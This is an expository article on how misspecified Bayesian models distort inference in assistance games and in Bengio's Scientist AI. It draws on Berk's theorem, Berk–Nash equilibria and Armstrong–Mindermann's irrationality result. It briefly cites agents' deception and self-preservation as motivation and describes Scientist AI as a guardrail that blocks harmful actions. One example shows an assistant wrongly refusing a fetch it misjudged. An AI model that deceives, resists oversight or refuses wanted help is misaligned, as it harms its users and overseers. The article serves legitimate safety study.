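# Misspecified models in assistance games and Scientist AI

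## Two designs that depend on Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference is a method for revising the probabilities of rival explanations as evidence comes in. Two proposals for safer artificial intelligence (AI) depend on it. In an assistance game, a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does, using an assumed rule for how people choose. Scientist AI, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's design for a system without goals of its own, infers how the world works from data, assuming that its set of candidate theories includes a true one. Either assumption can be false. The model is then misspecified, meaning that no candidate explanation, combined with the assumed link between explanations and evidence, describes how the data arise.

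### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A drawer holds ten coins. Nine are fair, and one is a trick coin that lands heads 75% of the time. Someone takes a coin at random, flips it three times and gets three heads.

Before the flips, the trick coin had a probability of 1/10. That is its prior. The likelihood is the probability that each hypothesis gives to the observed data: 1/8 for a fair coin, 27/64 for the trick coin. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.1125 against 0.0422, and rescaling the two numbers so that they sum to one gives the posterior, which is 27% for the trick coin. Seven more heads in a row would raise it to 86%. For any hypothesis $h$ and data $D$, Bayes' rule is

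$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The denominator only rescales the result, so people often shorten the rule to $P(h \mid D) \propto P(D \mid h)\,P(h)$, where $\propto$ means "is proportional to".

The hypothesis class is the set of explanations that start with a prior probability above zero. Any other explanation starts at zero and stays there, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Suppose the drawer secretly held a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. After a thousand flips of that coin, the calculation would still divide all the probability between "fair" and "trick", with nearly all of it on "trick". Realizability rules out such cases by assuming that the true explanation is in the class, with a prior above zero.

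### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced the assistance game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and the paper's title was their name for it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, from the person's behaviour. They saw two flaws in using it to build helpful machines. First, a robot that adopted the reward function of someone who wants coffee would want coffee too. Second, the method treats the person as an expert acting alone, but someone training a robot might sensibly slow down, explain things and show it where the spare coffee is.

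Their remedy is a game with two players, a human and a robot. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function $R$ that depends on a parameter $\theta$, which represents the human's goal. At the start, a state and a value of $\theta$ are drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees $\theta$. At every step, both players act, observe each other's actions, and receive the same reward. Because they share the reward, the robot gains by learning $\theta$ and the human gains by teaching it to the robot.

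Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of strategies needs nothing from the history of play except the current state and the robot's posterior over $\theta$. Everything the robot has learned about the person therefore sits in that one distribution, which changes with each human action by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})$$

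The likelihood in this update, $P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal})$, is the human model, the assumed rule for how likely each action is under each goal.

Their own example shows how much the robot's estimate depends on its model of the human. A person wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$, which is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot starts with every value of $\theta$ equally likely, and the person makes two staples. If the robot assumes that people make two staples when $\theta$ is below 1/3, one of each in the middle third, and two paperclips above that, its posterior is uniform between 0 and 1/3, and its best policy is to act as though $\theta$ were the average, 1/6. If it assumes instead that people maximise their immediate reward, it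 expects them to make two staples whenever $\theta$ is below 1/2, so the same action gives an average of 1/4.

A shrewd person would follow neither rule. In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, giving up a little immediate reward to inform the robot. They concluded that the person has an incentive to depart from what the robot assumes.

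### Boltzmann rationality

The most popular human model allows for mistakes but makes costly mistakes rare. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to unify many kinds of human feedback, from demonstrations to switching a robot off. In its simplest form, the probability that a person with goal $\theta$ picks option $a$ from a set of options $C$ is

$$P(a \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,R(a;\theta))}{\sum_{a' \in C}\exp(\beta\,R(a';\theta))}$$

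The person is exponentially more likely to choose better options, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they do so. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person comes closer to always taking the best option. If two options differ by one unit of reward, the person chooses the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 5$.

The robot infers a person's goal from their choices by applying the formula in reverse. For example, two goals might be equally likely, with one making option A better by one unit and the other making option B better by one unit. If the person chooses A, the posterior probability of the first goal is 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 5$. Whoever sets $\beta$ therefore decides how strongly a single choice counts as evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied a parameter of this kind in a simulated navigation task and found that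 the robot did best at intermediate values. If the robot treats the person as acting at random, it learns nothing from their actions. If it treats the person as perfect, many different goals lead to the same best path, so the person's actions can't show which goal they have.

Jeon and colleagues derive this formula as the maximum-entropy rule for someone whose choices come within a fixed margin of the best on average, meaning the rule that assumes the least additional structure. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a second derivation, from an agent that starts out indifferent and has limited energy to investigate its options, and points to successful uses of the formula in explaining bets and attention to adverts. These are decent reasons to use the formula as a default, but they don't establish that a given person behaves this way at a given task.

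The formula also needs the set $C$ of available alternatives, and *LESS is More* (2020) stresses how heavily the output depends on it. Two equally good routes each get a probability of 50%. If a near-copy of one is added, each of the three gets a third, so that route and its copy together get two thirds, even though the route is no better than before. In a demonstration nobody lists the options, so the designer has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the guess may be wrong.

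An assistance game needs some model of the human, because without one an action carries no information about goals. The model doesn't have to be the Boltzmann formula. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve these games that also relaxes the original assumption that the human is rational. But the model does have to be a good one. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain what people do when the reward is already known, it cannot be used to recover the correct reward from behaviour alone.

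### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals. They regard powerful agents as prone to deception and self-preservation. Scientist AI only estimates how probable statements are.

It has two parts. The world model generates theories, in the form of causal models, and weighs them by Bayes' rule. A theory's prior halves with every additional bit in its description, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. Its likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed data. The second part, the inference machine, answers questions. Ideally, its probability for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is an average over all theories $T$, weighted by their posteriors:

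$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(y \mid x, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

The averaging matters for safety. Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 90% and implies a 0.1% chance that some action causes harm, while a rival has the remaining 10% and implies a 50% chance. The average is about 5%, but a system that used only the leading theory would report 0.1%.

Computing that sum exactly is infeasible for any rich set of theories. Bengio and colleagues give the example of wet grass. The probability of wet grass given rain is easy to work out, but the probability of rain given wet grass requires adding up snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other cause, in all their combinations. So they propose training a neural network, on examples that the world model generates, to output approximate posterior probabilities directly. With this method, called amortized inference, most of the computation happens during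 training, and each later query takes little. They compare it to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although strong play takes a large network. When they wrote, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in single domains. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues from LawZero, the organisation building the system, describes the work as still under way.

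One intended use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail on other AI systems. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that it causes harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. If a safety instruction is ambiguous, the estimate is meant to cover every plausible reading. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a more refined test that compares the odds of harm if the system releases an output with the odds if it abstains.

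That paper also states realizability as a formal requirement. Every causal model in the class must have a prior above zero, and at least one must be correct, meaning that conditioning the prior on it yields the true distribution of everything in the framework. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that theories can be written in natural language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. LawZero presents the resulting safety case as an argument from assumptions that gives no absolute guarantee.

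### Where each design puts its assumption

An assistance game depends mainly on its human model, which links goals to behaviour. Its list of goals can also be incomplete, but completing the list would not be enough, because with a wrong human model the system would misinterpret the evidence for every goal. Scientist AI depends mainly on its list of theories. Each theory is a causal model that already determines how probable the data are, so it comes with its own likelihood, and the designer supplies no separate rule that could be wrong while all the theories were right.

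People appear in Scientist AI's data mostly as sources of claims. The 2026 design records such text as a communication act ("this source asserted X on this date") and treats the truth of X as an unknown to infer. Its theories then also have to explain whether people assert things because they are true, profitable, or fashionable. Scientist AI therefore needs a human model too, but it has to find one among its theories, whereas the designer of an assistance game writes one in by hand.

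### Four faults

Misspecification is one of several reasons a Bayesian system can give a bad answer, and they need different remedies. Bengio and colleagues name four. The posterior can be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior, and limited computing power keeps the network from matching the posterior anyway.

*Misspecification.* In a grid world from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person who looks only a few steps ahead heads for a reward at the bottom because the reward at the top is too far away to notice. A Boltzmann-rational person would take that path only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. A robot that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational therefore infers that the rewards are like this, even though the top reward may be far larger. Seeing the person repeat the behavior strengthens the error, because the posterior concentrates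 on the hypothesis with the smallest relative entropy (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) from the truth.

*A poor prior.* *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the person's next block must go on the side to make the intended shape, while the side and top are equally good for the other shape. The person, who makes no mistakes, places it on the side. The human model gives that action probability 1 under the intended shape and 1/2 under the other, so a prior $b$ for the intended shape becomes $2b/(1+b)$. A prior of 0.4 rises to 0.57, and the robot helps. A prior of 0.2 rises only to 0.33, which is too low, and the robot finishes the wrong shape even though it considered the true goal and its human model fits the person. More evidence usually fixes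 this, if there is time to gather it.

A robot can choose badly because it has too little data, even if all its assumptions are true. In the paperclip example, if the person maximises immediate reward and $\theta$ is 0.49, the person makes two staples. A robot that correctly assumes the person behaves this way can infer only that $\theta$ is below 1/2. It therefore uses the average, 1/4, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person. Making 50 paperclips and 50 staples would have been worth 50. A few more informative choices by the person would have fixed the mistake.

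Approximation error can leave a theory with almost no weight even if it is in the class, has a respectable prior and fits the data very well, because the search never came near it. Bengio and colleagues compare training their network to a search for every mountain in the world, with height standing for probability, by someone who can barely see and carries only an altimeter. Limited computing power also tilts the result towards theories that take less computation to use. For large molecules, the approximate posterior would favor chemistry's shortcuts over the underlying quantum equations. More computation might find an overlooked theory, but more data would not. As a partial safeguard, Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed. Until the search finds it, an overlooked theory contributes as little to the guardrail's estimate of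 harm as one that was never in the class.

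## What Bayesian updating does when every hypothesis is false

A Bayesian learner can become almost certain of something false. Suppose a learner watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 30% of the time or that it lands heads 80% of the time. Each starts with a probability of one half. Every head multiplies the odds on 30% by 0.3/0.8, which is 0.375, and every tail multiplies them by 0.7/0.2, which is 3.5. A head and a tail therefore multiply them by about 1.31. Because a fair coin lands heads and tails about equally often, the odds on 30% tend to keep growing.

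In natural logarithms, a head lowers the log-odds by 0.981 and a tail raises them by 1.253, an average gain of 0.136 per toss. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the log-odds are 13.6, so the odds are roughly 800,000 to 1. With 55 heads, the odds would be only 11 to 1, and about one run in ten produces the 57 or more heads that put the 80% hypothesis ahead. By 1,000 tosses, the 80% hypothesis is ahead in fewer than one run in 10,000.

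The hypothesis the learner now believes fits the data badly. If the coin really landed heads 30% of the time, the chance of 50 or more heads in 100 tosses would be about 1 in 45,000. The learner still believes it because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, and 80% fits even worse. Noticing the poor fit takes a separate test. The learner's predictions have also got worse. Before the first toss, it averaged the two hypotheses and gave heads a probability of 55%, which is close to the truth. After 100 tosses, the average is 30%.

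### Berk's theorem

The statistician Robert Berk worked out the general pattern. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that as data accumulate, the posterior closes in on a particular set of hypotheses even if the true one is missing. The set contains the nearest hypotheses, those with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. If $P$ is the true distribution of an observation $y$ and $P_h$ is the distribution under hypothesis $h$, the relative entropy is

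$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_h)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{P_h(y)}$$

This is how far the log-likelihood of $h$ falls below that of the truth, on average, per observation. With the fair coin, it is 0.087 for the 30% hypothesis and 0.223 for the 80% one. The difference, 0.136, is the drift in the log-odds.

The same reasoning works for any two hypotheses. The log-odds after $n$ independent observations are the prior log-odds plus $n$ log-likelihood ratios, and by the law of large numbers the average of those ratios settles at the difference between the two relative entropies. So, to a first approximation,

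$$\frac{P(h\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)}{P(h'\mid y_1,\dots,y_n)}\approx\frac{P(h)}{P(h')}\,e^{\,n\left[\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_{h'})-\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_h)\right]}$$

The likelihood ratio grows exponentially with the number of tosses while the prior stays fixed, so prior odds of a million to one against the 30% hypothesis would delay it by only about 100 tosses.

*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives a modern version that covers a continuous range of hypotheses. Any closed set that leaves out the nearest hypotheses loses its posterior probability exponentially fast, at a rate that depends on how much further its best member is from the truth than the nearest hypotheses are. This version assumes independent observations from one unchanging distribution, a bounded range of hypotheses and a prior that covers the whole range. It also limits how far any hypothesis's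 likelihoods can stray from the true ones, so no hypothesis can assign zero probability to something that actually happens. The learner becomes certain of the truth if the class contains it, because the truth has a relative entropy of zero, and becomes just as certain of something false if the class doesn't.

The hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy can differ from the one closest in ordinary distance. Suppose a coin lands heads 55.5% of the time and the only hypotheses are 30% and 80%. The 80% hypothesis is closer in percentage points, but the 30% hypothesis has the smaller relative entropy, so Bayesian updating eventually favors it.

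Berk also found that the posterior may never settle. An example is a fair coin with two hypotheses, that it lands heads 25% of the time or 75% of the time. Both are equally far from the truth, so the log-odds have no drift, and each surplus head multiplies the odds on 75% by three. In 37% of runs of 100 tosses, heads and tails differ by ten or more, which puts the odds at 59,000 to 1 or higher for one of two equally wrong hypotheses. If the tossing continues, the learner swings forever between near-certainty in one hypothesis and in the other, whatever the prior.

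Exact ties are rare, but the same overconfidence occurs in practice. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024) documents it in two high-profile applications, one in economics and one in neuroscience, and warns that a moderate change in the sample can easily shift the probability to a different model. The risk is highest when the competing models approximate the truth in very different ways, have a lot of flexibility that they don't share, and understate how variable the data are.

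### Credible intervals of the wrong width

A learner who estimates a quantity usually reports a credible interval, a range that holds, say, 95% of the posterior probability. With a correct model and plenty of data, about 95% of these intervals would also contain the true value if many people repeated the study. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem establishes this for well-behaved models by showing that the posterior approaches a bell curve whose width matches how much the best estimate varies from one data set to the next.

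Under misspecification, the posterior's variance can differ from the variance of the estimate across samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior still approaches a bell curve that narrows around the nearest hypothesis. The curve's variance is $V^{-1}/n$, where $V$ measures how sharply relative entropy rises around that hypothesis. But the estimate varies from sample to sample with variance $V^{-1}SV^{-1}/n$, where $S$ is the true variance of the slope of the log-likelihood at the nearest hypothesis. The two variances are equal in a correct model, because $S$ equals $V$, but they can differ by any amount in a false one.

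In their example, a learner estimates a mean by averaging $n$ measurements. It assumes that each measurement has a variance of 1, but the true variance is $\sigma^2$. The 95% credible interval extends $1.96/\sqrt{n}$ on either side of the estimate, when it should extend $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If $\sigma$ is 3, the interval contains the true mean only 49% of the time. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, it contains the mean 99.99% of the time and is twice as wide as it needs to be. Collecting more data doesn't help, because both widths shrink at the same rate. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for models with several layers of parameters, whose intervals can be overconfident or too cautious.

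In this example the learner at least converges to the right mean, and only its stated uncertainty is wrong. Setting β too high in an assistance game has a similar effect.

### When the posterior misses the nearest hypothesis

Berk's theorem describes the posterior's eventual behavior, which can take a long time to appear. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) built a simple regression problem in which the posterior first favors hypotheses other than the best one available.

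A fair coin toss determined how each data point was generated. On tails, the input variables were random and the output $Y$ was 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with a variance of 1/20. On heads, every input and the output were exactly zero. About half the points were therefore "easy" ones that lay exactly on the true regression line.

The learner considers linear models that use the first $p$ variables, for every $p$ from 0 to 50, or to 100 in a second experiment. The models' only false assumption is that the noise has the same variance everywhere. The nearest hypothesis uses exactly the four relevant variables with the correct coefficients, has the lowest possible average squared error, and correctly predicts the size of that error. It also has a substantial prior probability.

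The posterior nevertheless moved to models with many irrelevant variables. In the 50-variable experiment, the squared error of its predictions was about three times that of the nearest hypothesis until the sample reached 100 points, and its predictions had larger errors than the posterior implied. Bayesian inference recovered only with far more data, and recovery took much longer still with 100 variables. In a control experiment without the easy points, where the noise really was constant, the same method did very well, and raising the limit from 50 to 100 variables made almost no difference.

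The trouble comes from averaging. Each hypothesis has constant noise, but an average over many complicated hypotheses does not. At the easy points, where all the inputs are zero, their predictions nearly agree, so the average is narrow. Elsewhere they disagree, and it is wide. The spread of the real data varies in the same way, so the average has a high likelihood even though the individual models in it predict $Y$ poorly. The two-hypothesis coin is a simpler example, where putting 60% on "heads 30%" and 40% on "heads 80%" gives exactly a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, which neither hypothesis gives alone.

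Grünwald and van Ommen concede that their setup was "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this. But the effect doesn't depend on that exact setup, since it weakened but persisted when they moved the easy points slightly away from zero. Most changes of prior did not help, and standard alternatives to Bayesian model selection, including cross-validation, also had severe problems. Giving the data less weight in the update worked much better.

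With a finite list of variables, the failure is temporary. Their graphs suggest that it would be permanent with an infinite list, although they did not prove this. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved permanent failure for a more artificial classification problem. Guarantees for infinite classes exist, such as those in Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006), but they require considerably stronger conditions than learning with a correct model does.

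Scientist AI's theories can be of any length, so its hypothesis class is infinite and Berk's original theorem does not settle how it would behave. However, Grünwald and van Ommen point out that this kind of failure cannot occur if the class contains every mixture of its members. A class of arbitrary programs might come close to meeting this condition, because one program can choose at random between two others for each observation.

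### The best hypothesis for prediction and the best for action

Even a learner that reaches the nearest hypothesis may act badly on it, because relative entropy measures how well a hypothesis predicts observations on average, regardless of what is at stake in a decision.

Consider a pump that runs fast on some days, runs slow on others and occasionally bursts. The owner considers two hypotheses, both false.

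| | Fast | Slow | Bursts | Relative entropy from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0 |
| Hypothesis A | 61% | 38.9% | 0.1% | 0.041 |
| Hypothesis B | 40% | 58% | 2% | 0.083 |

Hypothesis A is almost right about ordinary days but understates the probability of a burst by a factor of 20. Hypothesis B has the correct probability for bursts and is badly wrong about everything else. The posterior concentrates on A because A is closer to the true distribution overall. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, then after 200 days, of which 120 are fast, 76 are slow and four are bursts, the odds are about 4,000 to 1 in favour of A.

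Suppose that insurance costs $100 a day and a burst costs $10,000, so insurance is worth buying whenever the daily probability of a burst exceeds 1%. The true expected loss is $200 a day. An owner who believes A estimates it at $10 and declines the insurance, while one who believes B buys it. An owner with no data, who gives the two hypotheses equal weight, also buys it, because the average probability of a burst is just over 1%. So updating on 200 days of evidence, including four bursts, leads the owner to decline insurance that is worth buying.

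Economists have found the same gap in more general settings. Massari and Newton (2020), in *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models*, note that Bayes' rule may fail to converge to the model whose actions yield the highest payoff, even among the models the learner considers. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's evolutionary analysis, *Which misspecifications persist?*, a worse-fitting model can survive against a better-fitting one because the better-fitting one leads people to less profitable actions.

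A false model can also be adequate for a given decision. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) describe a worker who faces a progressive income tax and wrongly thinks that the marginal rate is the same at every income. If the worker also assumes that tax is proportional to income, the nearest hypothesis sets the marginal rate equal to the average rate. This is lower than the true marginal rate, so the worker puts in too much effort. If the worker instead fits a straight line that need not pass through zero, its slope equals the true expected marginal rate at the worker's own level of effort. The effort is then optimal, even though the model is still false, because the decision depends only on that rate.

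### When the learner's actions shape the data

In the coin and regression examples, the learner's beliefs don't affect the data it receives. This is also roughly true of a system that learns from an archive, as Scientist AI mostly would. In an assistance game, the robot's beliefs influence its actions, and the person responds to those actions, so the robot's beliefs affect the evidence it gets.

Esponda and Pouzo extended Berk's result to this situation with the idea of a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour and a belief that sustain each other. It has two conditions. First, every action the learner takes must be optimal given the belief. Second, the belief must put all its probability on the hypotheses nearest to the truth, where each action counts in proportion to how often the learner takes it. If $\sigma(a)$ is the frequency of action $a$, $Q(\cdot\mid a)$ is the true distribution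 of its results and $Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)$ is the distribution under hypothesis $\theta$, the belief can include only the hypotheses that minimise

$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big)$$

Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, which, unlike an ordinary Nash equilibrium, does not require beliefs to be correct.

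Their 2026 survey includes the case of an overconfident worker whose average output is (ability + effort) × return. Suppose ability and return are both 1, but the worker is sure that ability is 2 and tries to learn only the return. Suppose also that effort $a$ costs $a^2/2$, so the best effort equals the return. At the correct effort of 1, output averages 2. The worker expected (2 + 1) × 1 = 3, and concludes that the return is only 2/3, since (2 + 1) × 2/3 = 2.

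The worker therefore cuts effort to 2/3. Average output falls to 1.67, which implies a return of 0.625, so the worker cuts effort again. Effort settles at about 0.618. The worker then expects an average output of (2 + 0.618) × 0.618, or 1.618, which is exactly what the true process produces. More data at this level of effort would only confirm the model's prediction of average output.

Trying a variety of actions doesn't necessarily expose the error. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and then watches a second one. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, so the feedback has no effect. The instructor doesn't allow for regression to the mean, and expects the second performance to equal the first plus some effect of the feedback. Because poor performances tend to be followed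 by better ones and good performances by worse ones, criticism appears to help and praise appears to do harm.

An instructor who praised every above-average performance and criticised the rest would conclude that criticism raises the next performance by 0.8 standard deviations and that praise lowers it by the same amount. This belief gives the instructor a reason to criticise more. Suppose that criticising an above-average performance harms the instructor's reputation by twice the performance's distance above the average. In equilibrium, the instructor then criticises 81% of performances, when 50% would be right. The belief stays wrong even though the instructor still regularly uses both praise and criticism.

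Behaviour may also never settle. A monopolist in the same paper chooses between a price of 2, at which average sales are 34, and a price of 10, at which they are 2. The monopolist assumes that demand follows a straight line and considers only a limited range of lines, which excludes the correct one. Data from the low price make the high price look better, with an expected revenue of 100 against 68, while data from the high price make the low price look better, with at least 53 against 20. Esponda and Pouzo show that the monopolist never stops switching and, in the long run, charges the high price one time in 36. This loses little revenue, because the low price is in fact the better one.

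When actions affect the data in this way, even a nearly correct model can do serious harm. Esponda and Pouzo give an example, taken from work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii. In Berk's setting, where actions don't affect the data, there is some reason to expect a nearly correct model to do little harm, because if the class contains a hypothesis very close to the truth, the one that updating settles on is at least as close.

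A person wants to know whether their ability is low (0.2) or high (0.4). The probability of success is effort × ability plus a base rate. Their ability is low and the base rate is 50%, but they believe the base rate is 49%. At an effort of 1, the true success rate is 70%, low ability predicts 69% and high ability predicts 89%, so the error is harmless. But effort is worthwhile only while the person is unsure, so it falls as they become more certain. At an effort of 0.01, the true rate is 50.2%, low ability predicts 49.2% and high ability predicts 49.4%. High ability's prediction is now closer to the true rate, so the evidence moves the person's beliefs away from the truth just as they are about to settle on it. Frick, Iijima and Ishii proved that beliefs in this example converge to the highest ability in the class whatever the person's real ability, however small the error in the base rate.

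## How a wrong model of human choice distorts the inferred goal

A robot with a wrong model of human choice can often still find a goal that fits what the person does, namely the goal that would have produced the behaviour if the person chose as the model assumes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls this behavioural misspecification, and notes that the inferred reward is well defined but need not be the person's own. How much the inferred reward differs from the person's own depends on what the model gets wrong.

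### What a human model can get wrong

The model may misjudge how noisy the person's choices are. In a Boltzmann-rational model, this means β is too high or too low. A robot that assumes too high a β will mistake a tired person's slip for a preference.

Other errors are systematic. A person who is short-sighted about money might take $50 today over $80 in a year, but prefer $80 in eleven years to $50 in ten. The first choice implies that a year's wait cuts the value of money by more than 37.5%, and the second implies a smaller cut. A robot that assumes a constant discount rate has to attribute one of the choices to chance or infer that the person especially values receiving money today. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive evidence that people discount the future unevenly, although the standard human models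 all use a constant rate.

The robot can also be wrong about the available options. Suppose someone drinks tea because the coffee machine is broken, but the robot thinks coffee was available. The robot assumes that the person values one drink one unit of reward more than the other, and starts with a 50% chance that it is tea. With a β of 1, the robot becomes 73% sure that the person prefers tea after seeing them drink it. It should have stayed at 50%, because without coffee the person would have drunk tea whichever they preferred.

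A robot can make a similar mistake about what the person knows. A driver who is busy avoiding traffic cones may not notice a patch of ice between them. If the robot assumes that the driver saw the ice, it has to conclude that the driver doesn't mind ice, or even likes it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tests a standard method on this kind of behaviour by letting it add an unknown bonus for driving over ice. People also learn as they go, so someone new to a town may eat at a bad restaurant three times before finding a good one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods, even those that allow for human error, assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed.

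A robot can also infer the wrong goal if it expects a person to be teaching when they are simply acting. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip game, a person who is simply acting makes two staples when θ is below 1/2, but a person who is teaching makes two staples only when θ is below about 0.446. If θ is 0.47 and the person is simply acting, a robot that expects teaching will see two staples and permanently rule out the true value.

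Finally, the person may care about something the robot's model leaves out. Suppose a driver takes a slow road to avoid passing a school. A robot that models drivers as caring only about time and fuel will infer that this driver cares little about either. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such omissions as inevitable. Skalse and Abate report a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising for only some of the things that matter can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

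### A wrong β

The effect of a wrong noise level is easy to calculate. Suppose a person picks A over B 70% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, the gap in value between A and B is

$$R(A)-R(B)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}=\frac{0.847}{\beta}$$

If the person's true β is 1, the gap in value between A and B is about 0.85. An assistant that assumes a β of 5 infers a gap of only 0.17, because someone that reliable would choose A far more often if A were much better. Suppose B is at hand and fetching A subtracts 0.5 from its value. Fetching A would still leave the person 0.35 better off, but the assistant expects a loss of 0.33, so it refuses.

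More data would only make the assistant more confident in its wrong estimate. After 1,000 choices, 700 of them for A, its 95% credible interval for the gap would run from about 0.14 to 0.20. An assistant that assumed a β of 0.2 would instead overestimate the gap at 4.2 and go to far too much trouble to fetch A.

The assistant still knows that A is better than B, and this holds for any number of options. Choices reveal only the product of β and the gap in value. If the true value is β and the assistant assumes $\hat\beta$, it therefore multiplies every gap by the same positive number:

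$$\hat R(a)-\hat R(b)=\frac{\beta}{\hat\beta}\,\big[R(a)-R(b)\big]$$

Multiplying every gap by the same number doesn't change how the options rank, even when they are gambles or long plans. The assistant refused to fetch A because it compared a shrunken benefit with a cost it had measured another way. If it had learned the cost from the same person's choices with the same wrong β, it would have shrunk the cost too, to 0.1, and fetched A.

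This protection disappears if the person's β varies from one situation to another. Suppose A is worth 1, B is worth 2 and C is worth 0. The person chooses between A and C at leisure, with a β of 4, and picks A 98% of the time. They choose between B and C in a hurry, with a β of 1, and pick B 88% of the time. An assistant that assumes a β of 2 throughout infers that A is worth 2 and B is worth 1. If it has room to pack only one, it packs A, even though B is worth more to the person. Assuming any other single value of β would still rank A above B, because the assistant would treat the more consistent choice as the stronger preference.

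### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

An AI cannot avoid these errors by learning the human model and the goal together from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In the paper, a "planner" is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, which different combinations of planner and reward function can produce. For example, someone who loses at chess may want to win but play badly, or may be losing on purpose.

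For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. A trivial example is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. Observing behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result from Everitt and colleagues about regret, the reward lost by not following the best policy. Whatever the robot does, there is some reward function that fits the evidence and under which the robot's regret is at least half the maximum possible.

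Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. Any pair that explains the behaviour is enough to reconstruct it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three absurd pairs come very close to that minimum:

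- The person wants nothing and would behave this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always picks the worst action by their own standards.

Every sensible explanation of a person's behaviour also has a reversed version, in which the goal is the exact opposite and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever goal it is given. The two reversals cancel out, so both explanations predict the same behaviour. The reversed version takes only a few extra bits to describe, so a preference for simplicity hardly distinguishes what a person wants from what they most want to avoid.

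The argument has some gaps. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the sensible explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages that can express operations such as negation briefly. Even then, a few extra bits can noticeably change the prior odds. Their theorem allows either a goal or its opposite to be more probable, but only by a limited amount.

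Their claim that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. They support it with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would need to state the size of every such effect and settle questions on which people disagree. Americans and Indians, for example, explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

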